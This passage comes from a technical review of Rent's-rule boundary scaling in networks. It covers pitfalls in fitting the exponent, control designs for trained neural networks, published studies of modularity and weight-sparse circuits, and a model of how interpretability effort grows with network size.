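The last group also looked for Region III at the other end of the plot. They dropped the smallest blocks one size at a time, as long as the fitted line underestimated their boundary counts and each removal raised R² by more than 0.001. This raised the exponent for a power grid from 0.712 to 0.743.

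The first two rules remove the points that disagree with a power law and then fit a power law to the rest, so with enough removals, almost any smooth curve will pass. It's safer to choose the range before looking at the slope, use the same range for the controls, and show the excluded points on the plot.

### A convincing exponent from a network without modules

In a complete graph, every node has a link to every other. There are no modules, because any block of a given size is the same as any other. In a complete graph of 1,000 nodes, each of the n nodes in a block has a link to each of the 1,000 − n nodes outside, so

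T = n(1000 − n)

A block of 10 nodes has 9,900 boundary links and a block of 500 has 250,000. The line between these two points has a slope of 0.83. Partzsch and Schüffny reported 0.827 for the worm's nervous system, and Bassett and colleagues reported a physical exponent of 0.828 for the human MRI network.

Using more points does not expose the problem. Repeated halving gives average block sizes of 500, 250, 125 and so on down to about 16, and a least-squares line through these six points also has a slope of 0.83, with a correlation of 0.993. Chai and Bassett found correlations above 0.99 and exponents of about 0.69 to 0.81 in their manuscripts. They took the correlations as confirmation of Rentian scaling, but a complete graph would also pass that test. Their comparison of the manuscripts with rewired controls is stronger evidence.

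As block size doubles from the smallest blocks to the largest, the local slopes are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.78 and 0.42. The slope starts near 1 and falls because of the boundary effect that produces Region II, whereas it would stay about the same in a network that followed Rent's rule. This boundary effect is the only reason the fitted exponent is below 1.

Rules for finding Region I help only partly. If the 10% limit applies to the boundary count itself, Hagen and colleagues' rule removes only the blocks of 500 and leaves a slope of 0.91.

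Complete graphs may sound artificial, but a standard neural network layer is very close to one. Take two layers of 500 neurons with a weight between every pair of neurons in different layers. The blocks with the fewest boundary links take half their neurons from each layer, and they have

T = n(1000 − n)/2

This is the same curve at half the height, so the slope is again 0.83. An analyst who counted every weight would get this exponent before training, after training, and after scrambling all the weights.

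The curve also appears in sparse networks if the blocks are poor. When nodes are assigned to blocks at random, a link leaves its block with probability of about 1 − n/N, where N is the number of nodes in the network, so the boundary count is about t·n·(1 − n/N) whatever the network's structure. A partitioning program that fails completely will therefore still produce a plausible exponent below 1.

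### Nine networks measured two ways

Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues provide the most useful test of how far exponents depend on method. They measured nine networks with both hMetis and box counting, and made 50 randomised copies of each network. To randomise a copy, they swapped the ends of pairs of links, replacing A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B, so every node kept its number of links. They made 20 swaps for every link in the network.

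| Network | Nodes | hMetis | Box counting (threshold 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power grid | 4,941 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Internet2 | 311 | 0.517 | 0.689 |
| Worm nervous system | 279 | 0.671 | 0.750 |
| Yeast proteins | 1,647 | 0.759 | 0.918 |
| Circuit s838 | 457 | 0.520 | 0.793 |
| Circuit s9234 | 5,809 | 0.745 | 0.797 |
| Circuit s953 | 440 | 0.722 | 0.833 |
| Circuit c5315 | 2,378 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
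| Circuit ibm01 | 12,732 | 0.619 | 0.868 |

Box counting gave a higher exponent than hMetis for every network except the power grid. The methods also ranked the networks differently. The circuit ibm01 had the second-highest exponent by box counting but the third-lowest by hMetis. Comparing one network's exponent from hMetis with another's from box counting would therefore be meaningless.

The worm's exponent is particularly unstable. A box-counting fit to all of its points had an R² of only 0.131. Removing Region II gave an exponent of 0.750 with a threshold of 0.1 and 0.916 with a threshold of 0.075. The fit with the 0.075 threshold had an R² of 1.000, but its slope was significant only at the 5% level despite being 48 times its standard error, which suggests that the line was fitted to just three points.

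Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues list earlier results alongside their own, including 0.740 for the worm and 0.901 for s953 from Bassett and colleagues. Both of these are physical exponents, so their differences from the new results are not evidence that partitioning methods disagree. Using hMetis, Bassett and colleagues found topological exponents of 0.77 for the worm and 0.73 for s953. The s953 value is almost identical to the 0.722 in the table. The worm's values differ more, perhaps because Bassett and colleagues excluded Region II from their fit, while Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues set no rule for excluding it from their hMetis curves.

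The randomised copies matter most for trained networks. When partitioned with hMetis, they also gave straight lines, with little variation between copies and hardly any Region II. Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues left the reason as an open question. A straight line under bisection is therefore no evidence of any particular structure.

Randomising raised the exponents by factors ranging from 1.03 for s953 (a rise of about 0.02) to 1.44 for ibm01 (about 0.27). Bassett and colleagues had found a larger gap of 0.08 on s953 with the same program, so the gap from controls can also depend on the details of the fit.

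Keeping each node's number of links in the random networks made almost no difference to the exponent under hMetis. Four kinds of random network had average exponents within about 0.01 of each other, except for Internet2, where they differed by 0.054. Under box counting, the four kinds gave visibly different curves.

Networks with higher modularity Q were more sensitive to randomisation under box counting (rank correlation 0.78), but under bisection with hMetis the correlation was only 0.17, which is indistinguishable from chance with nine networks. A gap under bisection shows that the real network is easier to cut than a random one, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how modular the network is.

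### Controls for a trained network

A control tests only what it randomises. For a trained network, three controls separate the possible causes of a low exponent.

The untrained initialisation is the same network with the random weights it had before training. Because the architecture is the same, the difference between the trained and untrained exponents combines all the effects of training. If the two exponents are equal, the measurement reflects only the architecture.

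The second control shuffles the trained weights within each layer. If a layer has several weight matrices, as attention layers do, each should be shuffled separately. Every layer then keeps the same set of weights, but they connect different pairs of neurons. Comparing this control with the trained network shows the effect of where training put the weights, and comparing it with the untrained network shows the effect of their sizes, since training often produces a few very large weights and many small ones.

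Shuffling also spreads strong weights evenly among neurons. In a trained layer, some neurons may have many strong connections and others almost none, which can affect the exponent even if the network has no modules. The third control preserves this unevenness by applying the A–B and C–D swap to the network's strongest weights, but only to two links that run between the same pair of layers. Every neuron stays in its layer and keeps its number of incoming and outgoing links, and only the neurons it connects to change. This control requires a threshold on the weights, because a fully connected layer already has every possible link and so allows no swaps.

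The controls divide the gap between the untrained and trained networks' exponents into three parts. Suppose the exponents are 0.92 for the untrained network, 0.90 after shuffling, 0.86 after rewiring and 0.80 for the trained network. Of the 0.12 gap, the sizes of the weights account for 0.02, the uneven distribution of links among neurons for 0.04, and the choice of which neurons to connect for 0.06. Only the last part is evidence that training organised the neurons into groups that are easier to separate, and even that part could come from a grid-like arrangement instead of modules.

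*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) shows why this separation matters. The study used human brain networks as fixed recurrent networks and trained only a simple output layer. Earlier researchers had credited the wiring when brain networks performed better than rewired copies, but the rewiring had also changed which connection carried which weight. Across 200 adult brains, this weight placement accounted for between 28% and 75% of the advantage, depending on the type of control.

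An intermediate network that kept the brain's wiring but placed the weights as the control did separated the effect of wiring from the effect of weight placement. One random copy of this network was not enough. In a group of five brains, the estimated effect of wiring could be anywhere from 0.01 to 2.07 standard deviations with single copies, while averaging over 50 copies gave 1.06. The shuffled and rewired controls for a trained network also need to be averaged over many random copies.

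A control may not preserve what it is supposed to, so an analyst should compare its link counts and total weights with those of the trained network. Bertamini and colleagues tested a control meant to preserve the total weight of each node's connections, and its totals correlated with the real ones at only 0.88. A slower method that searched for a better arrangement reached 0.9998. If the graph scales the connection strengths into each part to add up to 1, the analyst has to redo this scaling after the shuffle.

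The effective number of dimensions, recommended earlier for comparing trained and untrained networks, can also give a false positive. Suppose training makes all the neurons in a layer write mostly along a single direction. Any block of these neurons then has about one outgoing connection, whatever its size, and the exponent is near 0 even if there are no modules. Shuffling the weights would destroy this shared direction and create a large gap between the trained and shuffled networks' exponents. A better control for this count is to multiply the weight matrix by random rotations on both sides. This keeps the strength of every independent direction but spreads each one over all the neurons, so any remaining gap has to come from how the directions are divided among neurons.

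Features and subcomponents need a different control, because decomposing an untrained network may not produce comparable parts. It is simpler to build their graph from the trained network and then shuffle or rewire the links between each pair of layers.

### Reporting the difference

The main result should be the gap between exponents, reported with both exponents and the range of block sizes. *Comparing two classes* took a similar approach, dividing each exponent by the average for its rewired copies. The ratios were 0.44 for fungi and 0.59 for blood vessels in rodent brains, so both were much easier to cut than random networks with the same numbers of links per node.

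Expressing the gap in standard deviations of the controls, rather than as a raw difference, can mislead. Bertamini and colleagues examined whether the wiring advantage in 524 newborns depended on gestational age. When they measured the advantage in standard deviations, its correlation with gestational age was −0.14 using one control and +0.04 using another. The correlations were −0.14 and −0.12 when they used raw differences in performance. The signs differed in the first case because the spread of one set of controls changed with gestational age. Comparisons between small and large models would have the same problem if larger controls varied less, since the same gap in exponents would equal more standard deviations in the larger model.

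The number of controls limits the strength of the conclusion. With 50 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, which occurs when the real exponent is lower than those of all the copies. With 10 copies, it is 1/11, or about 0.09.

Training the same architecture from several random starts and measuring each network against its own controls would show how much the gap varies between networks. Repeated runs of the partitioning program are not enough to estimate the gap's uncertainty, because they measure only the program's own randomness. Training several networks takes a lot of compute for a large model but is easy for a small one.

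### Signs of a bad measurement

The most common problem is having too few levels of block size. A network of 500 nodes can be halved about nine times, which leaves perhaps four or five levels after excluding the largest and smallest blocks. For this reason, *Comparing two classes* used only fungal networks with at least 500 nodes, and still warned against reading too much into the exponents of networks that small. If removing one level changes the network's slope by as much as that slope differs from the controls' slopes, the data cannot support a conclusion.

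An exponent that depends heavily on the weight threshold is another warning sign. A fully connected layer gives the curve of a complete graph if no threshold is applied, while a very high threshold breaks the network into pieces, some of which have no boundary connections and so cannot appear on a logarithmic plot. Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues kept only the largest connected piece of their yeast network. A study that does the same with a trained network should report how many pieces it discarded. Chai and Bassett linked words that appeared within five words of each other, then repeated the analysis with limits of three and seven. An equivalent check on a trained network would repeat the analysis with the strongest 1%, 3% and 10% of weights. The controls should have the same number of links as the trained network at each setting, since a fixed cut-off would keep more links in whichever network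 had larger weights.

If the trained network's exponent is no different from the controls', we can't infer anything from it about what the network learned, however low the exponent is and however well the line fits. The network may still have modules, because small groups joined at random may appear only as a bump in the curve, so it is worth comparing the whole curves before giving up on the measurement.

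## What modularity studies of trained networks found

Nobody appears to have published a Rent exponent for a trained deep network under the name of Rent's rule or Rentian scaling, though an equivalent measurement could exist under another name, such as cut-size scaling, separator size or topological dimension. The nearest case is Shainline and colleagues' estimate for their neuron-like hardware, but a growth algorithm wired that network without any training. Its designers can raise or lower the exponent by changing how many connections go to the higher levels, so its value isn't evidence about learning.

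Researchers have divided trained networks into clusters of one or a few sizes and checked whether the clusters do different things. None of these studies measured a Rent exponent, although one published enough numbers to estimate it roughly.

### Clusters in the weights of image classifiers

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues treated neurons as nodes and the absolute values of weights as link strengths. They used spectral clustering to divide each network into 12 clusters and scored the result by its normalised cut. They then shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled copy the same way.

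Filan and colleagues mainly studied networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to classify small images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). After training, they pruned the networks, removing small weights until 90% of all weights were zero. Both before and after pruning, the networks were usually easier to divide into clusters than untrained ones. Those trained without a penalty on large weights were also reliably easier to divide than at least 98% of their shuffled copies. Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, made the clusters even clearer.

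The results were less consistent for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. After pruning, small ones were no easier to divide than their shuffled copies, but six large published networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, all were.

An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), tested whether the clusters come from learning or from the training algorithm alone. Some networks trained on 60,000 random images with random labels failed to learn them and ended up no easier to divide than their shuffled copies. Ten others memorised 3,000 such images, and all ten were easier to divide than every one of their 320 shuffled copies. Clusters therefore seem to come with learning, even when there is nothing meaningful to learn. They do not always appear, however. Of ten networks trained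 on shrunken grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, five were harder to divide than all their shuffled copies.

How modular a trained network is also depends on its task. Filan and colleagues trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side. A separate part of the network could process each digit, and these networks were more modular than their shuffled copies by a wider margin than networks trained on two images of the same digit. In theory, modules should help on such tasks. According to *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, the number of examples a non-modular network needs can grow exponentially with the dimensionality of a modular task, while the number a modular network needs does not grow with it. This is a reason to build modular networks, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will find them.

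### A rough exponent from the published cuts

Filan and colleagues repeated the test on pruned networks with 4, 7 and 10 clusters, which makes it possible to estimate how the boundary grows with block size. They point out that the normalised cut divided by the number of clusters is roughly the share of a cluster's connection weight that leads outside it. If the clusters are about equal in size and the neurons have similar total weights, a block's boundary count is proportional to its size times this share. Going from ten clusters to four makes the blocks 2.5 times as large, so

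p = 1 + log(share at 4 clusters / share at 10 clusters) / log 2.5

The table applies this to their averages over ten networks.

| Training data | Network | Share leaving, 10 clusters | 7 clusters | 4 clusters | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Trained | 71% | 65% | 50% | 0.61 |
| MNIST | Shuffled | 74% | 67% | 51% | 0.60 |
| MNIST, dropout | Trained | 67% | 60% | 46% | 0.59 |
| MNIST, dropout | Shuffled | 74% | 67% | 51% | 0.59 |
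| Fashion | Trained | 70% | 62% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Fashion | Shuffled | 73% | 66% | 50% | 0.59 |
| Fashion, dropout | Trained | 65% | 58% | 43% | 0.56 |
| Fashion, dropout | Shuffled | 73% | 67% | 50% | 0.59 |

The shuffled copies also have slopes around 0.6, which look low. These blocks contain between a tenth and a quarter of the network, and at that size the boundary effect of Region II is strong. A layered network is also easy to cut between layers, like a chain, whatever its weights.

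Training changed the height of the line more than its slope. In networks trained on MNIST with dropout, about 10% less weight leaves the clusters than in the shuffled copies, at all three cluster sizes. All of a single neuron's weight goes to other neurons in both the trained and shuffled networks, so the gap must arise in blocks smaller than any that Filan and colleagues examined.

We can estimate the average exponent over those smaller blocks. The networks had up to 1,818 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, so ten clusters average about 180 neurons each. For the share to fall from 100% at one neuron to 67% at 180, the average exponent has to be 0.92. The same calculation gives 0.94 for the shuffled copies. Across all four conditions, the trained networks' exponents are between 0.92 and 0.94, only about 0.01 to 0.02 below those of their shuffled copies.

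This derived estimate assumes equal clusters, and the gap could be concentrated at one block size. Still, it suggests that a small image classifier is hard to divide, and that training lowers the exponent only slightly, about as much as real wiring does in the worm, where Bassett and colleagues found a gap of 0.02. The 2020 paper came to a similar conclusion without using an exponent, describing its trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". With only two clusters, none of the MNIST or Fashion-MNIST networks was significantly easier to divide than its shuffled copies.

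### Whether the clusters have separate functions

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters found in a network's weights have functions of their own. They divided each image classifier into 16 clusters, or 32 for ImageNet networks, and then split each cluster by layer. They compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They measured importance, which is how much the network's performance dropped when they removed the group, and coherence, which is how consistently the group's neurons responded to the same features of an image.

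The clusters contained more unusually important groups of neurons than expected by chance, although the average group was not always more important than a random one. The groups were reliably more coherent than random ones, except when coherence was measured by image class. Neurons in a cluster tended to share some visual property, but there was no reliable sign that clusters specialized in classes such as ships or trucks. This held even for clusters based only on weights, which is evidence that the weights carry some information about what the neurons do.

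Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on MNIST with different penalties and dropout rates, and kept the 249 that learned the task adequately. Dropout raised modularity more than any weight penalty did, because groups of neurons became near-copies of one another. They had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. They suggest that this duplication may also explain the dropout effect that Filan and colleagues found. If so, the larger gaps in the table above partly measure redundancy. Identifying duplicate neurons saves an analyst work, but duplication doesn't divide the task into parts.

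Lange and colleagues ran the same analysis on 500 untrained networks and found that clusters based on inputs already disagreed with clusters based on outputs. Training reduced this disagreement only slightly. Much of the agreement among the output-based methods was also present before training, while the agreement among the input-based methods appeared only with training.

### Training networks to separate

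If ordinary training produces weak clusters, an added penalty can favour stronger ones. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced one such method, brain-inspired modular training, in *Seeing is Believing* (2023). It gives each neuron a position in space and penalises every connection, with longer connections penalised more. It also swaps neurons to shorten connections, but only occasionally because this step is slow.

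Unlike ordinary training, this kind of training favors short wires, so it should lower the Rent exponent. But short wires give even a grid a low exponent, so a low value after this training would need a separate test for modules.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a penalty that ignores distance. They divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into k clusters and paired each cluster on one side with one on the other. Clusterability is the sum of the squared weights connecting paired clusters, divided by the sum of all the squared weights. An arbitrary division gives a clusterability of about 1/k. The table shows their results for Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, before and after two rounds of further training with the penalty.

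| Clusters (k) | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Golechha and colleagues conclude that clusters in pretrained models are "highly enmeshed". But with four or more clusters, their algorithm did about as well as an arbitrary division, so a better search might still find more separate clusters. They also compared their results with 1/k rather than with shuffled weights. Filan and colleagues did compare networks with shuffled copies, and found small differences in networks that would also look enmeshed by the 1/k standard.

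The penalty has a much clearer effect. Golechha and colleagues assigned neurons to clusters arbitrarily before training, because starting from the algorithm's clusters gave no lasting benefit. A one-layer transformer still learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) with no interaction left between its clusters.

### Smaller circuits without more specialisation

An earlier workshop abstract by Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, reported that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the ten CIFAR-10 labels. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour. The 2025 paper confirms only that the circuits are smaller.

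Golechha and colleagues measured circuit size by removing connections one after another, keeping only those needed to recognise a given label. The circuits in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the penalised one. The connections between clusters make up only 0.37% of the network's parameters by the researchers' count, so deleting them cannot account for the difference. The penalty must have changed how the rest of the network was organised.

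They tested for specialisation by running the network with only one cluster switched on, then only that cluster switched off. In the penalised network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But groups of neurons in the ordinary network also specialised in particular labels, so the specialisation can't be attributed to the penalty. In a version of Google's Gemma language model trained on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised by topic with or without the penalty, and the penalised model performed worse.

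The evidence from GPT-2 is hard to use because the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the same chart. According to the main text, the chart shows that only one or two clusters of the penalised model can handle most examples alone. According to an appendix, it shows that three of the four clusters are each sufficient for many examples.

A network can separate into clusters without specialising. For example, its four clusters could each attempt the whole task, with the last layer adding up their answers. Almost nothing would pass between the clusters, so the clusterability score would be nearly perfect. The penalty used to raise that score in training depends only on where the weights are, so it does not favour a useful division of labour over this duplication.

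*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) also found that a network built with modular structure could have fairly high structural modularity and almost no functional modularity. Three measures of specialisation all rose as the connections between subnetworks became sparser, but specialisation was assured only when those connections were very sparse.

A low boundary count in a trained network is therefore not enough to show that its blocks have separate functions. The Rent exponent has this limit too, and it also cannot distinguish nested modules from a grid.

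### Weight-sparse transformers

Penalizing connections between clusters requires choosing the clusters in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues avoided this by limiting the number of connections throughout the network. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

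Gao and colleagues trained sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other part of the model at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for the tasks.

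Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

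Gao and colleagues also counted the connections between each of three circuits and the rest of the network, which is the kind of boundary count that Rent's rule uses.

| Task | Main components | Connections to the rest of the network | Per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 |

The string-closing circuit uses only nine of its 41 connections for its task. Its parts also serve other purposes, so a small circuit can have a much larger boundary. Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without examples of the task, but doubted it for the other two circuits.

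The simplified description of the bracket circuit leaves out another 59 components, which add 1,217 connections. Including them brings the total to 65 components and about 1,500 connections. The slope between the smaller and larger counts is 0.70, but this isn't a usable Rent exponent because it comes from two blocks chosen by hand for one task. The six main components also have more than twice as many connections each as the other 59, which by itself pulls the slope below 1.

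These models would nevertheless be a good place to measure a proper exponent, because OpenAI has released their weights and most of the weights are exactly zero. An analyst would not need to choose a threshold and could directly apply the control that swaps the ends of links. Sparsity by itself should not produce a low exponent, since a sparse random graph has an exponent near 1. The residual stream would still need careful treatment, because many neurons can read the same coordinate.

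A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in an ordinary Pythia model. This leaves open how the weights combine into larger parts.

### When specialisation does appear

Several studies from 2026 found clearer specialisation, and their methods suggest what the clusterability penalty lacked. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on five arithmetic rules at once. They penalised the size of every weight, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero without specifying any clusters.

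They silenced weights one at a time and measured the effect on each rule's answers to find the part of the network used for each rule. Keeping only the weights important for one rule preserved most of the accuracy on that rule and reduced accuracy on the others. They also scored how concentrated each weight's influence was on particular rules. In the deepest set of hidden weights, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first set of weights remained mostly shared between rules.

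So pressure on the wiring can produce specialisation in some settings. Each rule had its own output neurons, which gave the later layers an obvious place to divide. The penalty also let the network keep whichever connections the rules needed, whereas Golechha and colleagues fixed the boundaries beforehand. Shi and colleagues defined their subnetworks by function and did not measure how many connections run between them, so their result doesn't show that the parts are easy to separate.

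Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, encouraged specialisation directly, without constraining the weights. They divided a layer of an image classifier into 4, 8 or 16 modules. For each image, only the module with the strongest response stayed active. A second term in the training objective spread the images evenly among the modules. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance.

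Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with the clusterability penalty and found that it reduced accuracy without producing modules that specialised by meaning. Golechha and colleagues also found no such specialisation, but they saw no loss of performance on most of their tasks. In a further comparison, modules that all stayed active during training still specialised, but they relied on one another and did not work well alone. Specialisation and separability can therefore each occur without the other.

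Mixture-of-experts models send each input to a few of many subnetworks called experts. The experts are separate by design, but Rossigneux and Haroun caution that this does not guarantee that they have meaningful roles. Some researchers therefore train for both separation and meaningful roles. Golechha and colleagues describe MONET, a model whose experts learn to handle different types of input without being assigned them. In a Rent measurement, the experts would fix the boundary count at one block size even before training. Learned structure could appear only as a difference from an untrained model, either inside the experts or in how groups of experts depend on each other.

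Some functional modules are separate subspaces, meaning sets of directions in a layer's activations, rather than groups of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such subspaces in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. One test used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, trained on 11 tasks from cognitive science. For two tasks with nothing in common, they removed one part of the activity at a time. Their score is high when each removal harms performance on one task but not the other.

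Groups of neurons separated the tasks with a score of 0.59 in networks with one type of neuron, but 0.00 in networks with another type (tanh). In the tanh networks, allowing a rotation of the axes raised the score to 0.37, and also allowing the axes to be stretched and skewed raised it to 0.47. A Rent exponent measured on the neurons of a tanh network could therefore miss a real separation. However, subspaces are much easier to fit than groups of neurons because there are far more of them to choose from. Saha and colleagues tested their subspaces by removing them on new data. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much separation the extra freedom can create.

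### Block sizes and what an exponent would add

The studies cover a narrow range of block sizes.

| Study | What it divided | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Filan and colleagues | A whole network of up to 1,818 neurons | About 150 to 450 neurons, with one test on halves |
| Hod and colleagues | Whole networks or single layers | 16 or 32 clusters, then split by layer |
| Lange and colleagues | One layer of 64 neurons | Rarely more than 6 clusters, so about 11 neurons or more on average |
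| Golechha and colleagues | One weight matrix at a time | Halves to eighths, usually quarters |
| Gao and colleagues | Circuits for single tasks | 4 to 7 main components |
| Shi and colleagues | All the weights | One subnetwork per rule, or per set of rules |
| Rossigneux and Haroun | One or two layers of 512 neurons | 32, 64 or 128 neurons on average |
| Saha and colleagues | The activations of one layer | Two subspaces and a remainder |

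Only Filan and colleagues divided the same kind of network at several sizes, and their range of 150 to 450 neurons covers less than two doublings. Rossigneux and Haroun found that using more modules split the categories more finely while keeping related classes together, which resembles nesting. But they trained a new network for each number of modules, so the small modules are not parts of the large ones. *Neural Sculpting* (2023), by Shreyas Malakarjun Patil, Loizos Michael and Constantine Dovrolis, is the closest attempt at finding nested modules. They pruned networks trained on tasks made of nested subtasks and tried to recover the hierarchy, but did not report how boundary counts grow with module size.

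Counting the connections that leave blocks of many sizes would show whether training organises a network at every scale or only at one. For example, a penalty could split two fully connected layers of 500 neurons into four equal groups with no connections between them. A block of 10 neurons within one group, half from each layer, would have 4,950 boundary connections before the split and 1,200 after it. A block of 100 would have 45,000 before and 7,500 after. The slope between these two sizes on a log-log plot would fall from 0.96 to 0.80.

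Each quarter is still fully connected inside, so the network has no nested modules, but an analyst who fitted a line to blocks of 10 to 100 neurons could mistake that fall for evidence of them. The full curve would reveal the mistake, because its local slope keeps falling as blocks approach 250 neurons, where the boundary count reaches zero. If modules were nested over several levels, the boundary count would keep rising and the exponent would stay below that of the controls across the whole range.

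The functional tests could also be repeated at each level of the nested division. Hod and colleagues' comparison with random groups, for example, would work on blocks of 30, 100 or 300 neurons. If small blocks passed and large ones did not, an analyst could summarise the small blocks but would have no grounds for treating the large ones as units. These tests would substitute for the list of known functional modules that How and Navlakha had for cells.

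## From an exponent to a forecast of interpretability effort

A Rent exponent describes how the number of connections crossing a block's boundary grows with the block's size. Forecasting interpretability effort also requires knowing how much work a given number of crossing connections creates, which nobody has measured. Any such forecast therefore depends on assumptions and fails if any of them is wrong.

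### Adding up the work

Suppose a network of N parts forms a nested hierarchy in which every module contains b smaller ones, and researchers study it from the bottom up. They start with single parts, then work out how b parts combine into a module, how b of those modules combine into a larger one, and so on up to the whole network. At each step they use their summaries of the smaller modules and ignore what is inside them, much as one thermometer per room is enough in Simon's building.

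We assume that the effort needed to understand a module of n parts is proportional to T(n)^a, where a describes how quickly effort grows with the number of connections, T(n). If researchers can deal with each connection separately, a = 1. If they have to check every pair of connections for interactions, a is about 2, and if they have to check every group of three, it is about 3.

The total follows in four steps:

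1. By Rent's rule T = t·n^p, so one module costs t^a·n^(ap).
2. The network has N/n modules of that size, so together they cost t^a·N·n^(ap − 1).
3. Modules one level up are b times as large, so each level costs b^(ap − 1) times as much as the level below.
4. Adding up all the levels, of which there are about log_b N, gives the total effort.

The result depends on whether ap is below or above 1:

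- If ap < 1, each level costs less than the one below. The sum approaches a fixed multiple of the cost of the single parts, and total effort grows as N.
- If ap = 1, every level costs the same, and total effort grows as N log N.
- If ap > 1, each level costs more than the one below. The largest modules dominate, and total effort grows as N^(ap).

The table shows this calculation for a network of 1,000 parts with b = 10 and the earlier values t = 4 and p = 0.6.

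| Module size | Modules | Boundary count of each | Cost of level, a = 1 | Cost of level, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 16 | 1,592 | 25,358 |
| 100 | 10 | 63 | 634 | 40,190 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 252 | 252 | 63,697 |
| Total | | | about 6,500 | about 145,000 |

Most of the work goes into the individual parts when a = 1, but when a = 2 the largest share goes into the final step of putting the whole network together.

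The last row of the table is suspect, because a block that large is in Region II. *Network architecture of energy landscapes in mesoscopic quantum systems* (2018), which measured Rent exponents for networks from quantum physics, also notes that the rule overestimates the connections of large blocks. Those blocks dominate the total when ap is above 1.

This affects the amount of effort more than its growth rate. Someone putting the whole network together still has to deal with the boundaries of its ten main modules, which have 634 connections in total. In general, the b modules inside a larger one together have b^(1 − p) times as many boundary connections as the larger one would have under Rent's rule. This factor is constant, about 2.5 here, so counting the inner boundaries instead of the outer one doesn't change the growth rate. If the Region II shortfall always begins at the same fraction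 of the network, it also reduces the effort for small and large networks by about the same factor.

### What different exponents imply

The next table shows how much the effort increases when a network becomes 1,000 times larger. The values are long-run growth rates. For a = 2 and p = 0.50, effort grows as N log N, so that value is calculated for growth from a million parts to a billion.

| Rent exponent | Example | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
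|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Square grid | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 32,000 |
| 0.73 | Computer chip | 1,000 | 1,900 | 24,000 | 3.7 million |
| 0.78 | Human brain (DSI) | 1,000 | 3,200 | 48,000 | 10 million |
| 0.93 | Small trained classifiers (rough estimate) | 1,000 | 15,000 | 380,000 | 230 million |

If a = 1, effort eventually grows linearly with network size for every p below 1, so p affects the total effort but not the long-run growth rate. With b = 2, the whole job takes up to 3.4 times as much effort as studying the single parts when p = 0.5, and up to 15 times as much when p = 0.9. When p is high, growth becomes close to linear only in very large networks. At p = 0.9, going from 1,024 parts to about a million multiplies the size by 1,024 and the effort by about 1,470.

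If a = 2, effort grows linearly only for exponents below 0.5, and all the brains and chips that Bassett and colleagues measured were well above that. With the chip's exponent of 0.73, effort grows as N^1.46, so a network a thousand times larger takes about 24,000 times the effort. With the brain's exponent of 0.78, effort grows as N^1.56, and the same increase in size takes about 48,000 times the effort. An error of 0.05 in p therefore changes the forecast by a factor of two for a thousandfold increase in size, and by a factor of four for a millionfold increase.

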